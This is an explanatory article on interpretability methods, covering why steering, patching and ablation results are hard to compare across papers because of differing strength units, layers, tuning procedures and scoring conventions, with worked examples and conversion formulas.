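# Why results from steering, patching and ablation experiments are hard to compare: units, layers, tuning and scoring conventions

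## What do steering, patching and ablation experiments measure?

In steering, patching and ablation experiments, a researcher changes some of the numbers that a language model computes between its input and its output, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and measures how the output changes. These deliberate changes, called interventions, provide much of the causal evidence in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how models arrive at what they write. A correlation between an internal number and a behaviour might be a coincidence, but that is much less likely if changing the number also changes the behaviour.

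Results are hard to compare because the size of the effect depends on the researcher's settings as well as on the model, and papers seldom use the same settings.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms that much interpretability work has since adopted. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a running vector called the residual stream at every token position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions,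 and an MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Any of these intermediate values is called an activation.

The length of a vector is its norm, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²), where d is the number of entries. It matters here because most models rescale the stream before each part of a layer works on it. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version, RMSNorm, which skips the mean:

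LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ)/σ + b

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

The model learns g and b in training. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm; the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026). In either formula, doubling every entry of x doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result doesn't change. The attention heads and the MLP therefore receive the direction of the stream but not its length.

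The effect of adding a vector to the stream therefore depends on the stream's norm. Suppose the added vector has norm 5 and is perpendicular to the stream. It turns the stream by about 27 degrees if the stream has norm 10, but by only about half a degree if the stream has norm 500. *GeoNorm* (2026) notes that the stream's norm typically grows with depth, so differences of this kind are common between layers.

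After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and converts it into one score per token in its vocabulary, the logit. A formula called softmax then turns logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is meaningful because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The effect of a logit change on a token's probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to one token's logit raises its probability from 50% to about 88%, but from 1% to only about 7%.

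### One prompt, before anyone intervenes

In the indirect-object task, a model completes a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They built their sentences from 15 templates and filled in random names. Each name is a single token, which makes the answer easy to score. The task became a standard test bed. The flowers sentence comes from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024).

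Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives substantial probability to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model, probably because it requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name. The unmodified model's score on nominally the same task is therefore 99%, roughly 80% or 49%.

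### Three interventions

**Steering** adds a vector to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the stream at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, and the coefficient α sets the steering strength. Researchers usually compute v from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, on the prompt "weddings" and on a blank prompt, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they added the resulting vector at the best layer, more than 90% of the model's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. On the flowers prompt, the same vector would probably make continuations like "the bride" more likely and "Mary" less likely. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023),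 in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over hundreds of paired examples to get a less noisy vector than a single pair would give.

A steering experiment measures how a model's output changes when a multiple of the direction v is added to its activations. Too small a multiple has no visible effect, and too large a one makes the model's performance collapse. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. A clear response shows that the later layers are sensitive to v. It is weaker evidence that the model uses v without steering, and a large enough change in almost any direction will affect the output somehow. For that reason, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared learned steering vectors with random vectors of the same length and found that the learned ones shifted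 the target behaviours substantially more.

**Patching** replaces an activation with the activation from the same place in a run on another input:

a(clean input) ← a(corrupted input)

The clean input is the flowers prompt. A corrupted input keeps its form but removes the information that determines the answer. An example is "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has three different names and no obvious recipient. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an attention head at the last token. The researcher then runs the clean prompt, replaces that head's output with the saved one, and runs the later layers as usual. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops, the head carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

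The copy can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Corrupting part of a clean run tests whether that part is necessary for the behaviour, while restoring part of a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Corrupting them one at a time changes nothing, because the other head still produces "Mary", so both look irrelevant. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings "Mary" back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one removes "Mary", but restoring only one does not bring it back.

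**Ablation** replaces an activation with an uninformative value:

a ← ā

The value ā may be zero or an average over many inputs. Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the identity of the name but keeps the grammatical information. In the flowers prompt, a head whose output had favored "Mary" as the next word would then come closer to favoring names in general.

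An ablation measures how well the rest of the model does without a component, which is not quite the same as what the component does. Wang and colleagues found a group of heads, the "name movers", that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Knocking out all of these heads together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name took over. The 5% drop alone would suggest that the name movers matter little, although they are normally the main heads behind the answer.

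The names of the methods don't help much to tell experiments apart. Miller and colleagues treat patching as one type of ablation, while Heimersheim and Nanda describe zero and mean ablation as types of patching.

### The four choices behind a reported number

In any steering, patching or ablation experiment, the researcher has to decide how large a change to make, where to make it, how to choose those settings, and how to score the effect.

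In steering experiments, the coefficient α sets the size of the intervention, but it has no common scale. The vector added to the residual stream is αv, so its length depends on the length of v, and its effect depends on the norm of the stream at that point. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), a single fixed α would be negligible at one point in a model and overwhelming at another. Rescaling the vectors to a common length helps only within one layer; Raj does this and still warns against comparing α across layers or models. In response, papers have adopted several competing formulas for steering strength. Patching and ablation have no such coefficient, and the size of the intervention is the distance between the original activation and its replacement.

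Place means layer and token position. Turner and colleagues add their vector at the start of the prompt, so in the flowers sentence it would be added to the opening tokens. Panickssery and colleagues add theirs at every position after the prompt, so it keeps acting for as long as the model writes. In ablation, place also covers whether the researcher cuts a whole component or only a connection between two components.

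Researchers generally try many layers and strengths and report a good one, so it matters which data they used to find it. Panickssery and colleagues picked the layer with the largest effect on held-out test questions, the same kind of data on which they report results. Raj chose the layer and coefficient on one set of examples, then kept them fixed and tested on another. The first procedure is more likely to favour a layer that did well by chance, though the risk may be modest because the effect peaks at similar layers for all seven behaviours.

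Finally, experimenters choose how to score the result, such as by a logit difference, a probability, an accuracy or a rating from another language model. This choice can matter a lot, as the John and Mary figures showed.

The table sets out these choices for two steering results with a strength of 2 and one ablation result of 87%.

| | Turner and colleagues: coefficient 2 | Panickssery and colleagues: multiplier 2 | Wang and colleagues: 87% |
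|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Twice the raw difference between two prompts | Twice an average difference, rescaled to a common norm across behaviours | Replacement by an average over three-name sentences |
| Place | Start of the prompt, one layer of GPT-2-XL | All tokens after the prompt, layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat | Attention heads outside the proposed circuit, GPT-2 small |
| Selection | Search over layers and coefficients | Layer sweep at multipliers of −1 and 1, then a range of multipliers | Heads traced back from the logits by patching |
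| Score | GPT-3.5 judges whether the text is on topic | GPT-4 rates the behaviour from 1 to 10 | Ratio of mean logit differences |

The two coefficients of 2 don't show which model was steered more strongly, because they multiply vectors of different lengths, in residual streams of different norms, over different stretches of text. How Turner and colleagues searched for the first coefficient is also unclear. They report that they usually searched between 3 and 20, which excludes the 2 used in their topic experiment.

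The 87% needs a different kind of unpacking. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit, a subset of the model said to carry out the task, made up of 26 attention heads. To test its faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour survives with only the circuit intact, they ablated the attention heads outside it and divided one average by another:

faithfulness = mean logit difference of the circuit / mean logit difference of the full model

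The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. This figure is not the percentage of sentences the circuit gets right or the percentage of relevant heads it contains, and it is not typical of individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the percentage varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference, which is the divisor, was close to zero on those prompts. Computing the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of averaging first and then dividing.

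Miller and colleagues also kept the circuit fixed and changed the ablation method. When they cut connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone preferred "Mary" to "John" more strongly than the full model does. Cutting connections is arguably the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues described the circuit in terms of connections. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven earlier patching and ablation papers and found that no two had used the same one.

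## How do papers state the strength of a steering intervention?

A steering strength of 2 is ambiguous unless the paper states the unit. It may mean two units of the model's own activations, twice the length of the steering vector, or twice the typical length of a residual stream vector.

In all of these cases the researcher adds a vector of some length in a chosen direction. Write v̂ for the steering vector v scaled to length 1, and δ for the length added. Additive steering is then

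h′ = h + δv̂

and the conventions differ only in how they set δ. Each one multiplies a coefficient by a reference length. Papers report the coefficient, but not always the reference length.

Even δ is not enough to tell how large the change was for the model, because that also depends on the stream's norm. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, therefore measures the change relative to the activation it was made to:

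ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For additive steering, this realised displacement is δ/‖h‖. Srivastav steered seven models from one language to another and found that the same coefficient gave very different values of ρ across layers and models. ρ is defined for a single token at a single layer, so one steering run with a fixed δ has many values of ρ if the tokens have different norms.

### Reference lengths taken from the steering vector or the data

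The formula h′ = h + αv covers two conventions, because some researchers first scale v to length 1 and others don't.

If v has length 1, α is the added length in the model's own activation units, which is called raw scaling. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered five models toward saying that a question can't be answered, and list the final raw coefficients. The coefficient was 5.21 for Llama 3.1 and 3,038.93 for Gemma 3. The typical residual norm at the chosen layer was about 8 in Llama 3.1 and about 60,779 in Gemma 3, so the almost 600-fold difference in coefficients doesn't mean that Gemma 3 was steered almost 600 times as hard.

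In vector-relative scaling, v keeps its original length and α is a multiple of that length. A coefficient of 1 then adds exactly the difference between the contrasting sets of examples. Activation Addition (Turner and colleagues) and *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) both use this scaling. Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery and colleagues) varies it slightly by rescaling the vectors to a common norm and using that norm as the unit.

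Some directions have no natural length. Srivastav finds a "language axis" by principal component analysis, which returns directions of length 1, and so has to take a length from somewhere else. The formula is

h′ = h + αΔd

where d is the axis and Δ is the average distance between the two languages' activations along it. If v is the full difference between the two averages, then Δ = ‖v‖cos(v, d). The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.5, a coefficient of 1 on Srivastav's axis adds half as much as a coefficient of 1 on the difference vector. Comparing the two methods at equal coefficients would have put the language axis at a disadvantage from the start. Srivastav compared them at matched ρ instead, in one 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. The axis switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the difference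 vector in 11.2%.

Strength can also be stated relative to the spread of the data. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method, as shifting the outputs of selected attention heads toward a "truthful" direction. The strength α is the number of standard deviations σ of the activations along that direction, so the shift is δ = ασ. This is appealing because a value three standard deviations from the mean is unusual in any model, whatever its activation units.

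Converting standard deviations to vector-relative units depends on how the standard deviation, σ, is computed. Suppose the averages of truthful and untruthful examples lie four standard deviations apart, where σ measures the spread within each set. Adding the whole difference vector is then a push of four standard deviations. But if the researcher computes σ over both sets together, the gap between them adds to the spread. With sets of equal size, σ becomes √5 ≈ 2.24 times as large, and the same push is only about 1.8 standard deviations. A head's output also passes through a matrix before it enters the residual stream. The matrix can stretch or shrink the push, so a push of size δ at the head generally has a different size in the stream.

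Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide yet another reference. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature has an activation of its own, which is zero on most text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, set the added length to

δ = f · a_max

where a_max is the highest activation on record and f is what they call the steering factor. A factor of 1 adds as much of the feature as its strongest known example contains.

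Wu and colleagues extend this to steering vectors that don't come from an SAE, where the unit means something slightly different. For a difference vector, the "activation" is the length of the stream's projection onto v̂, and a_max is the largest value in the benchmark's own evaluation texts. For an SAE feature, a separately trained encoder computes the activation, and Wu and colleagues took its maximum from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features. A maximum can only go up as one searches more text, so the two values of a_max aren't quite the same kind of quantity. This probably did little harm within the benchmark, because Wu and colleagues tuned f separately for every method and concept, but it matters more to someone who wants to reuse a factor elsewhere.

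Clamping looks similar but gives a different δ. Wu and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet set a feature's activation to a chosen value instead of adding to it. If the feature currently has activation a and its direction has length 1, clamping it to k times the maximum adds

δ = k · a_max − a

Clamping a feature to its maximum activation has the same effect as adding that maximum if the feature is inactive. When the feature is already at its maximum, clamping with k = 1 changes nothing, while addition doubles the activation. A reader who knows k and a_max but not the feature's original activation a can therefore convert between the two methods only for tokens on which the feature was inactive.

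### Reference lengths taken from the residual stream

Residual-relative scaling gives strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Researchers have computed that norm in at least four ways.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, steered small DeepSeek reasoning models to backtrack more or less often while working on a problem. They averaged the activations of all tokens in their dataset into one vector, and rescaled each steering vector to the norm of that average:

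δ = ‖mean of h‖

Hiramatsu and colleagues reverse the order. They take the norm of each token's activation first and average afterwards:

δ = c · (mean of ‖h‖)

The two recipes are easy to confuse because "the mean activation norm" could describe either. They give different lengths because activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged as vectors. Suppose every token's activation has a shared part of length 60 and, perpendicular to it, an individual part of length 80, so that each activation has norm 100. If the individual parts cancel out across the dataset, the average vector has norm 60. A strength of 1 is then 60 units under the first recipe and 100 under the second. The norm of the average can never exceed the average of the norms, but the size of the gap depends on the model, the layer and the text.

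Lim and colleagues measure ‖h‖ at the last token of each prompt and use the median over prompts to set δ = c · (median of ‖h‖). They then add the vector at every token position. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead average the norm over the response tokens in the dataset that lacks the target behaviour. They also define their "weak", "intermediate" and "strong" coefficients separately for each model and layer, so an intermediate strength may be a different fraction of the norm at different layers.

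The fourth way needs no average. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the push to each token as it comes:

δ = α‖h‖

Here ρ equals α on every steered token. This is the only one of the four conventions in which the reported number is the realised displacement.

Lim and colleagues call their calibration "norm-relative", but the label would fit the other three equally well. It would even fit Zhou's, which uses the norm of the steering vector. A "norm-relative strength of 0.5" could therefore mean half of any of these norms.

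Finally, a few methods rotate the activation instead of adding to it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes one of them, Angular Steering, among its baselines and states that its angle has no directly comparable additive strength. One can still work out ρ. Let p be the length of the part of h that lies in the plane of rotation. Turning that part through an angle θ moves the activation by

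‖h′ − h‖ = 2p · sin(θ/2)

If only a tenth of the norm lies in the plane, a 90-degree rotation gives ρ ≈ 0.14, so a large angle can be a small change. A paper also has to specify whether θ is the angle of rotation or the final direction within the plane, since in the second case tokens with different starting directions rotate by different amounts.

| Strength stated as | Added length δ | Example | What a reader needs to find ρ |
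|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on a vector of length 1 | α | The final coefficients of Lim and colleagues | Residual norm |
| Multiple of the vector's own length | α‖v‖ | Turner and colleagues; Zhou | Vector norm, residual norm |
| Multiple of the distance between two classes along an axis | αΔ | Srivastav | Δ (or vector norm and cosine), residual norm |
| Standard deviations along the direction | ασ | Inference-Time Intervention | σ, the head's output matrix, residual norm |
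| Multiple of the maximum activation | f · a_max | Wu and colleagues | a_max, residual norm |
| Norm of the average activation | ‖mean of h‖ | Venhoff and colleagues | That norm, token norms |
| Fraction of the mean or median norm | cR | Hiramatsu and colleagues; Lim and colleagues | R, token norms |
| Fraction of each token's norm | α‖h‖ | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Nothing further |
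| Rotation angle | 2p · sin(θ/2) | Angular Steering | Share of the norm in the plane |

### Converting one strength into another

For additive steering in the residual stream, the conversions follow from the fact that every convention describes the same δ:

δ = α_vec‖v‖ = α_sd σ = f · a_max = cR = ρ‖h‖

Here α_vec is a vector-relative strength, α_sd is a strength in standard deviations and c is a fraction of the typical norm R. To convert, multiply by the old reference length and divide by the new one. For example, a vector-relative strength becomes a residual-relative one by

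c = α_vec · ‖v‖/R

So the most useful numbers to have are the vector norm and the residual norm, both at the layer of intervention. With both, the reader can convert between most of the conventions in the table. If the paper leaves out the vector norm, the reader can't convert a vector-relative coefficient into a length. If it leaves out the residual norm, the reader may know that the researchers added a vector of length 20 but not whether that was small or large relative to the residual stream.

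Some steering vectors have no natural length that could serve as a unit of strength. Lim and colleagues built their direction from three difference vectors, one for each of three sets of unanswerable questions. They scaled each vector to length 1 and then extracted the component that the three had in common, which has length 1 by construction. They added 5.21 units in Llama 3.1, or 65% of the typical norm, but this can't be expressed as a multiple of the final vector's natural length. The lengths of the three original vectors would help, though one would still have to decide how to combine them.

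The cosine between the stream and the steering vector is easier to forget. It doesn't affect ρ, but it does affect how far the stream turns, and after normalisation only the stream's direction counts. If ψ is the angle between h and v, adding a vector turns the stream by an angle φ with

tan φ = ρ sin ψ / (1 + ρ cos ψ)

When the steering vector v is half as long as the residual stream vector (ρ = 0.5), adding it turns the stream by about 27 degrees if the two are perpendicular, 19 degrees if they are 60 degrees apart, and 30 degrees if they are 120 degrees apart. If v points exactly along the stream, adding it makes the stream longer without turning it. Two steering runs with the same ρ can therefore change the input to the next attention head by different amounts. Adding v and subtracting v are also not mirror images unless v is perpendicular to the stream.

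None of these formulas includes which token positions were steered, and converting between them can't recover that information. Srivastav tested steering only the last token of the prompt, only the tokens that the model generates, and both. All three can have the same α, the same δ and even the same ρ per token, even though they alter very different numbers of activations. Multiplying ρ by the number of steered tokens would give a total dose only if a push to the first word of a prompt counted as much as a push to the last, and I see no reason to expect this.

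### A worked example: fear and damaged buildings

Zhou's study shows how much the choice of unit matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged from photographs whether buildings were safe after earthquakes. Without steering, it flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe ones. Zhou used photographs unrelated to damaged buildings to compute a "fear" vector, the average activation on frightening scenes minus the average on neutral ones. Adding half of this vector raised the share flagged to 75.7%.

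The average residual norms at the three layers concerned, 22 to 24, were about 244 to 391, and the direction norms were 33 to 59. If the smaller values belong together and the larger values belong together, one full residual norm is

244/33 ≈ 7.4 or 391/59 ≈ 6.6

times the length of the vector, which agrees with Zhou's own "roughly seven times". Pairing the values the other way round would give anything from 4 to 12, so even a paper that reports both norms should ideally report them layer by layer.

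Zhou chose the strength on a separate task, in which the model sorted photographs into four emotional categories. The table uses a ratio of 7 to convert the strengths tested on that task.

| Vector-relative strength | Added length | Residual-relative strength | Photographs labelled "fear" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.4% | 0.611 |
| 0.5 | 17 to 30 | about 0.07 | 12.9% | at least 0.519 |
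| 1 | 33 to 59 | about 0.14 | 17.9% | 0.339 |
| 2 | 66 to 118 | about 0.29 | 60.4% | 0.368 |

Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the four categories, and guessing would score 0.25. The model still worked with half a vector added but did badly with a whole one. Suppose another researcher searched the same model in steps of 0.1 of the residual norm, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does. The first step above zero would be about 0.7 in Zhou's units, which is past the strength Zhou settled on. The second would be about 1.4, where the model had probably stopped working properly, so this researcher might well conclude that the fear direction is useless.

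### Which reference length is better?

Zhou argues for measuring steering strength in units of the vector's own length, because that length has an empirical meaning. One unit is the difference the model shows between a frightening scene and a neutral one. One residual norm would be about seven times larger than any such difference in the data, and Zhou expects steering at that strength to push the model far outside its normal range and produce degenerate text.

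The first half of this argument seems right to me as a reason for reporting the number.

The second half is more about the size of the coefficient than the unit. Residual-relative scaling doesn't require a strength of 1, and a strength of 0.07 would have given Zhou the same intervention. Using the vector's own length as the unit doesn't guarantee a natural result either, since a single unit already ruined the model's accuracy on the emotion task. One likely reason is that Zhou measured the contrast at the last token of the prompt but added it throughout the prompt and the answer. If the intervention also ran at all three layers at once, the additions would have accumulated.

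Strong steering doesn't always break a model. Lim and colleagues settled on 0.65 of the typical norm for three of their five models, while allowing at most 10% invalid outputs during calibration. In Zhou's model, the same fraction would be about four and a half vector lengths.

The vector's length also depends on the examples used to compute it. In one experiment in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, about 90% of the training examples came from a single cluster of topics, and the vector, computed by subtracting an overall average, had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction of that topic. One unit of this vector therefore contains 0.85 units of topic and only about 0.53 units of everything else, including the concept the researcher wanted. Another researcher with better balanced examples would get a vector of a different length for the same concept, so a strength of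 1 would mean something different.

According to the same paper, a fraction of the token's residual norm "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". It also lets a researcher give several vectors the same δ regardless of their original lengths. Lim and colleagues make a similar case for their median, because a raw coefficient doesn't represent the same relative change in every model.

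Coefficients divided by the median norm have "the same meaning" geometrically, but their effects on behaviour can still differ a lot. Lim and colleagues' raw coefficients span a factor of about 580 across the five models. Dividing by the median norm reduces this to a factor of 13, which is a large improvement but still not a common scale. Four models needed a normalised strength of 0.50 or 0.65, while Gemma 3 needed 0.05.

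Lim and colleagues attribute Gemma 3's small coefficient to its large residual norm. That can't be the whole explanation, because a residual-relative strength is already divided by that norm. Much of the norm may come from a component that is nearly the same for every token and so doesn't help distinguish one text from another. If the part that varies had a hypothetical norm of 5,000, the push of 3,039 would be about 61% of it, in line with the other models. Testing this would require measuring how activations vary around their average.

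A vector-relative strength compares the size of the intervention with a difference that occurs in the data, while a residual-relative strength compares it with the size of the activation being altered. The two units measure different things, so there is little point in ranking them. Anyone who has the norms of both the steering vector and the activation can compute both strengths.

### When a few tokens have extreme norms

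The mean norm, the median norm and the per-token norm are nearly equal when all tokens have similar norms. In some models, a few tokens, often including the first one in the prompt, have much larger norms than the rest, which makes the three values differ.

Take 100 tokens, of which 99 have norm 100 and one has norm 10,000. The median is 100. The mean is (99 × 100 + 10,000)/100 = 199, almost twice the norm of an ordinary token. For the norm of the average vector, suppose as before that the ordinary tokens share a component of length 60 and that the rest cancels out. If the extreme token is perpendicular to this component, the average vector has norm √(59.4² + 100²) ≈ 116, compared with 60 if one leaves the extreme token out. A nominal strength of 0.1 then has these effects:

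| Reference length | Push to an ordinary token | ρ there | Push to the extreme token | ρ there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median norm | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Mean norm | 19.9 | 0.20 | 19.9 | 0.002 |
| Norm of the average vector | 11.6 | 0.12 | 11.6 | 0.001 |
| Each token's own norm | 10 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |

Scaling by the mean lets the one extreme token in a hundred double the steering strength for the other 99. Scaling by the median steers ordinary tokens at the intended strength but hardly changes the extreme token. Per-token scaling changes every token by the same fraction, which means adding a vector of length 1,000 to the extreme token. Whether such a large addition matters depends on how much later tokens draw on that token. The issue doesn't arise if the extreme token is in the prompt and the researcher steers only newly generated tokens.

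Lim and colleagues found that the mean and median norms differed by only about 1% at their selected layers. This is reassuring for their own calibration, but they measured only the last token of each prompt and then steered every position. Neither figure would reflect an extreme norm at the first token.

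## Are larger models easier to steer, or does the answer depend on the units?

Some researchers have found that steering works better in larger models, some that it works worse, and some that size makes no clear difference. The unit used to measure steering strength may well explain part of the disagreement, because the lengths of the steering vector and the residual stream both vary between models. But nobody has yet shown that the choice of unit can produce a size trend by itself.

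The most direct test is *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026), an audit of 17 openly available models from five developers. The models range from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Wu, Zhao and Chen first applied a simple steering recipe that makes larger models look easier to steer, and then corrected it.

### A rise from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

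Wu, Zhao and Chen computed a direction for a concept such as Paris by averaging a model's activations over a few sentences about Paris and subtracting the average over ten neutral sentences. Some of the Paris sentences name the city and others only describe it, as in "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". The researchers then added the direction while the model read neutral prompts such as "My favourite … is", and checked whether words like "Paris" and "Eiffel" became more likely.

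The simple recipe adds the difference vector at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient, and uses the change in the probability of the target's first token as the score. In the Qwen3 family, this score rose with each increase in model size, from 0.6B to 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B.

Wu, Zhao and Chen call these units raw, but they are vector-relative in the terms used above because the vector keeps its own length. That length was 0.12 to 0.27 times the residual norm, depending on the model, and the ratio didn't track model size. The same coefficient therefore made a relative change more than twice as large in one model as in another.

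This is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the scores rise with model size. If the dose rises and falls as models get larger, we would expect the scores to do the same. Five scores unrelated to size would fall in ascending order only once in 120 times, so something that changes steadily with size probably raised them.

The score is one possible explanation. The same logit change affects a word's probability differently depending on where that probability starts, so steering would look stronger in larger models if the target words were less improbable there before steering. This is only a guess, but comparing the models' probabilities for those words without steering could test it.

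### The corrected measurement

For the corrected version, Wu, Zhao and Chen set the strength as a fraction of the residual norm. They also changed the score to a contrast between two concepts:

effect = change in [log p(target words) − log p(control words)]

If Tokyo is the control for Paris, a vector that makes all city names more likely gets no credit. A concept passes if its own direction raises the target relative to the control, the control's direction raises the control relative to the target, and random directions do neither.

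The first test used one fixed setting, two-thirds of the way through the model at a strength of one residual norm. The expanded test used 24 concepts and a search over three layers and five strengths, with the setting chosen on some concepts and scored on the others.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed setting | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
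| Pass rate, held-out setting | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect, held-out setting | +9.4 | +17.2 | +6.9 | +13.2 | +13.1 |

With held-out settings, most concepts pass at every model size, although steering appears to break down in larger models at the fixed setting. Some of the variation in the first row may be due to the small number of concepts. The initial set had eight, and every rate in the row is a multiple of one eighth, so the fall from 0.50 to 0.25 may come from just two concepts.

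The fixed strength was also very high, at 1, and the search started at 0.25. In sample texts from Llama 3.1 8B, a push of 0.2 of the residual norm gave a fluent story set on a "Parisian street", while 0.35 made the model repeat "Parisian" over and over. Such a strong push can still make Paris words more likely on a short prompt, but the audit's effect sizes don't measure how well one can steer a model that has to write readable text.

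Across the five models, the average effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73). There are about four and a half doublings between 0.6B and 14B, so the estimate implies a total rise of about 1.4, compared with an average effect of 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that they detected no trend, but they do not claim that steerability is constant. They estimate that ruling out a slope of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

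Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about size in general. Wu, Zhao and Chen computed it by resampling concepts while keeping the same five models, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models. But the effect varies a lot between neighbouring models, nearly doubling from 0.6B to 1.7B and then falling by more than half at 4B. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, +0.30, with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. Over the whole range of sizes, that interval is consistent with a rise or a fall larger than the average effect. Testing more concepts would do little to narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only five models.

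The slope also depends on where the series stops. Qwen3 32B had an effect of only +4.9, and including it would turn the slope negative, to about −0.7. Wu, Zhao and Chen reasonably left it out because they had searched the models of 24B and above on a coarser grid. That grid had no strength below 0.5, so it may have missed the best setting for the 32B model.

Steering had a clearly positive effect in all five of the largest models, from +4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B to +22.9 in Gemma 2 27B. Small models from different families also differ widely. The effect was +29.4 in Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and +6.9 in Qwen3 4B. Someone comparing models across families could therefore easily mistake a difference between developers for an effect of size.

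### Which correction removed the rise?

According to Wu, Zhao and Chen, correcting any one of three choices (the units, the score or the fixed setting) removes the apparent rise. To separate the causes, they tested both units with each way of choosing the setting. But they used the contrast score throughout, so three of the eight possible combinations remain untested.

| Score | Raw units, fixed setting | Residual-relative, fixed setting | Raw units, held-out setting | Residual-relative, held-out setting |
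|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | Rises with size | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Contrast between concepts | +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) | No significant trend | No significant trend | +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) |

The table tests only one of the three corrections on its own, the change of score. The first column shows that the rise was no longer statistically significant after that change, even with raw units and a fixed setting, so the units can't have produced the rise alone. The table doesn't show whether correcting only the units would remove the rise, because it has no result for the first-token score with residual-relative units at the fixed setting. It also has no result for changing only the setting.

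Even that test is not very strong, because the interval from −0.02 to +0.62 only just includes zero. A somewhat larger experiment might have found a significant rise with raw units.

The interval in the last column is about eight times as wide as in the main analysis, although the units and the method of selection are the same. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the wider intervals to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of independent prompts should widen an interval by at most a factor of √2 (about 1.4), so there must be another reason. Perhaps the search selected different layers or strengths.

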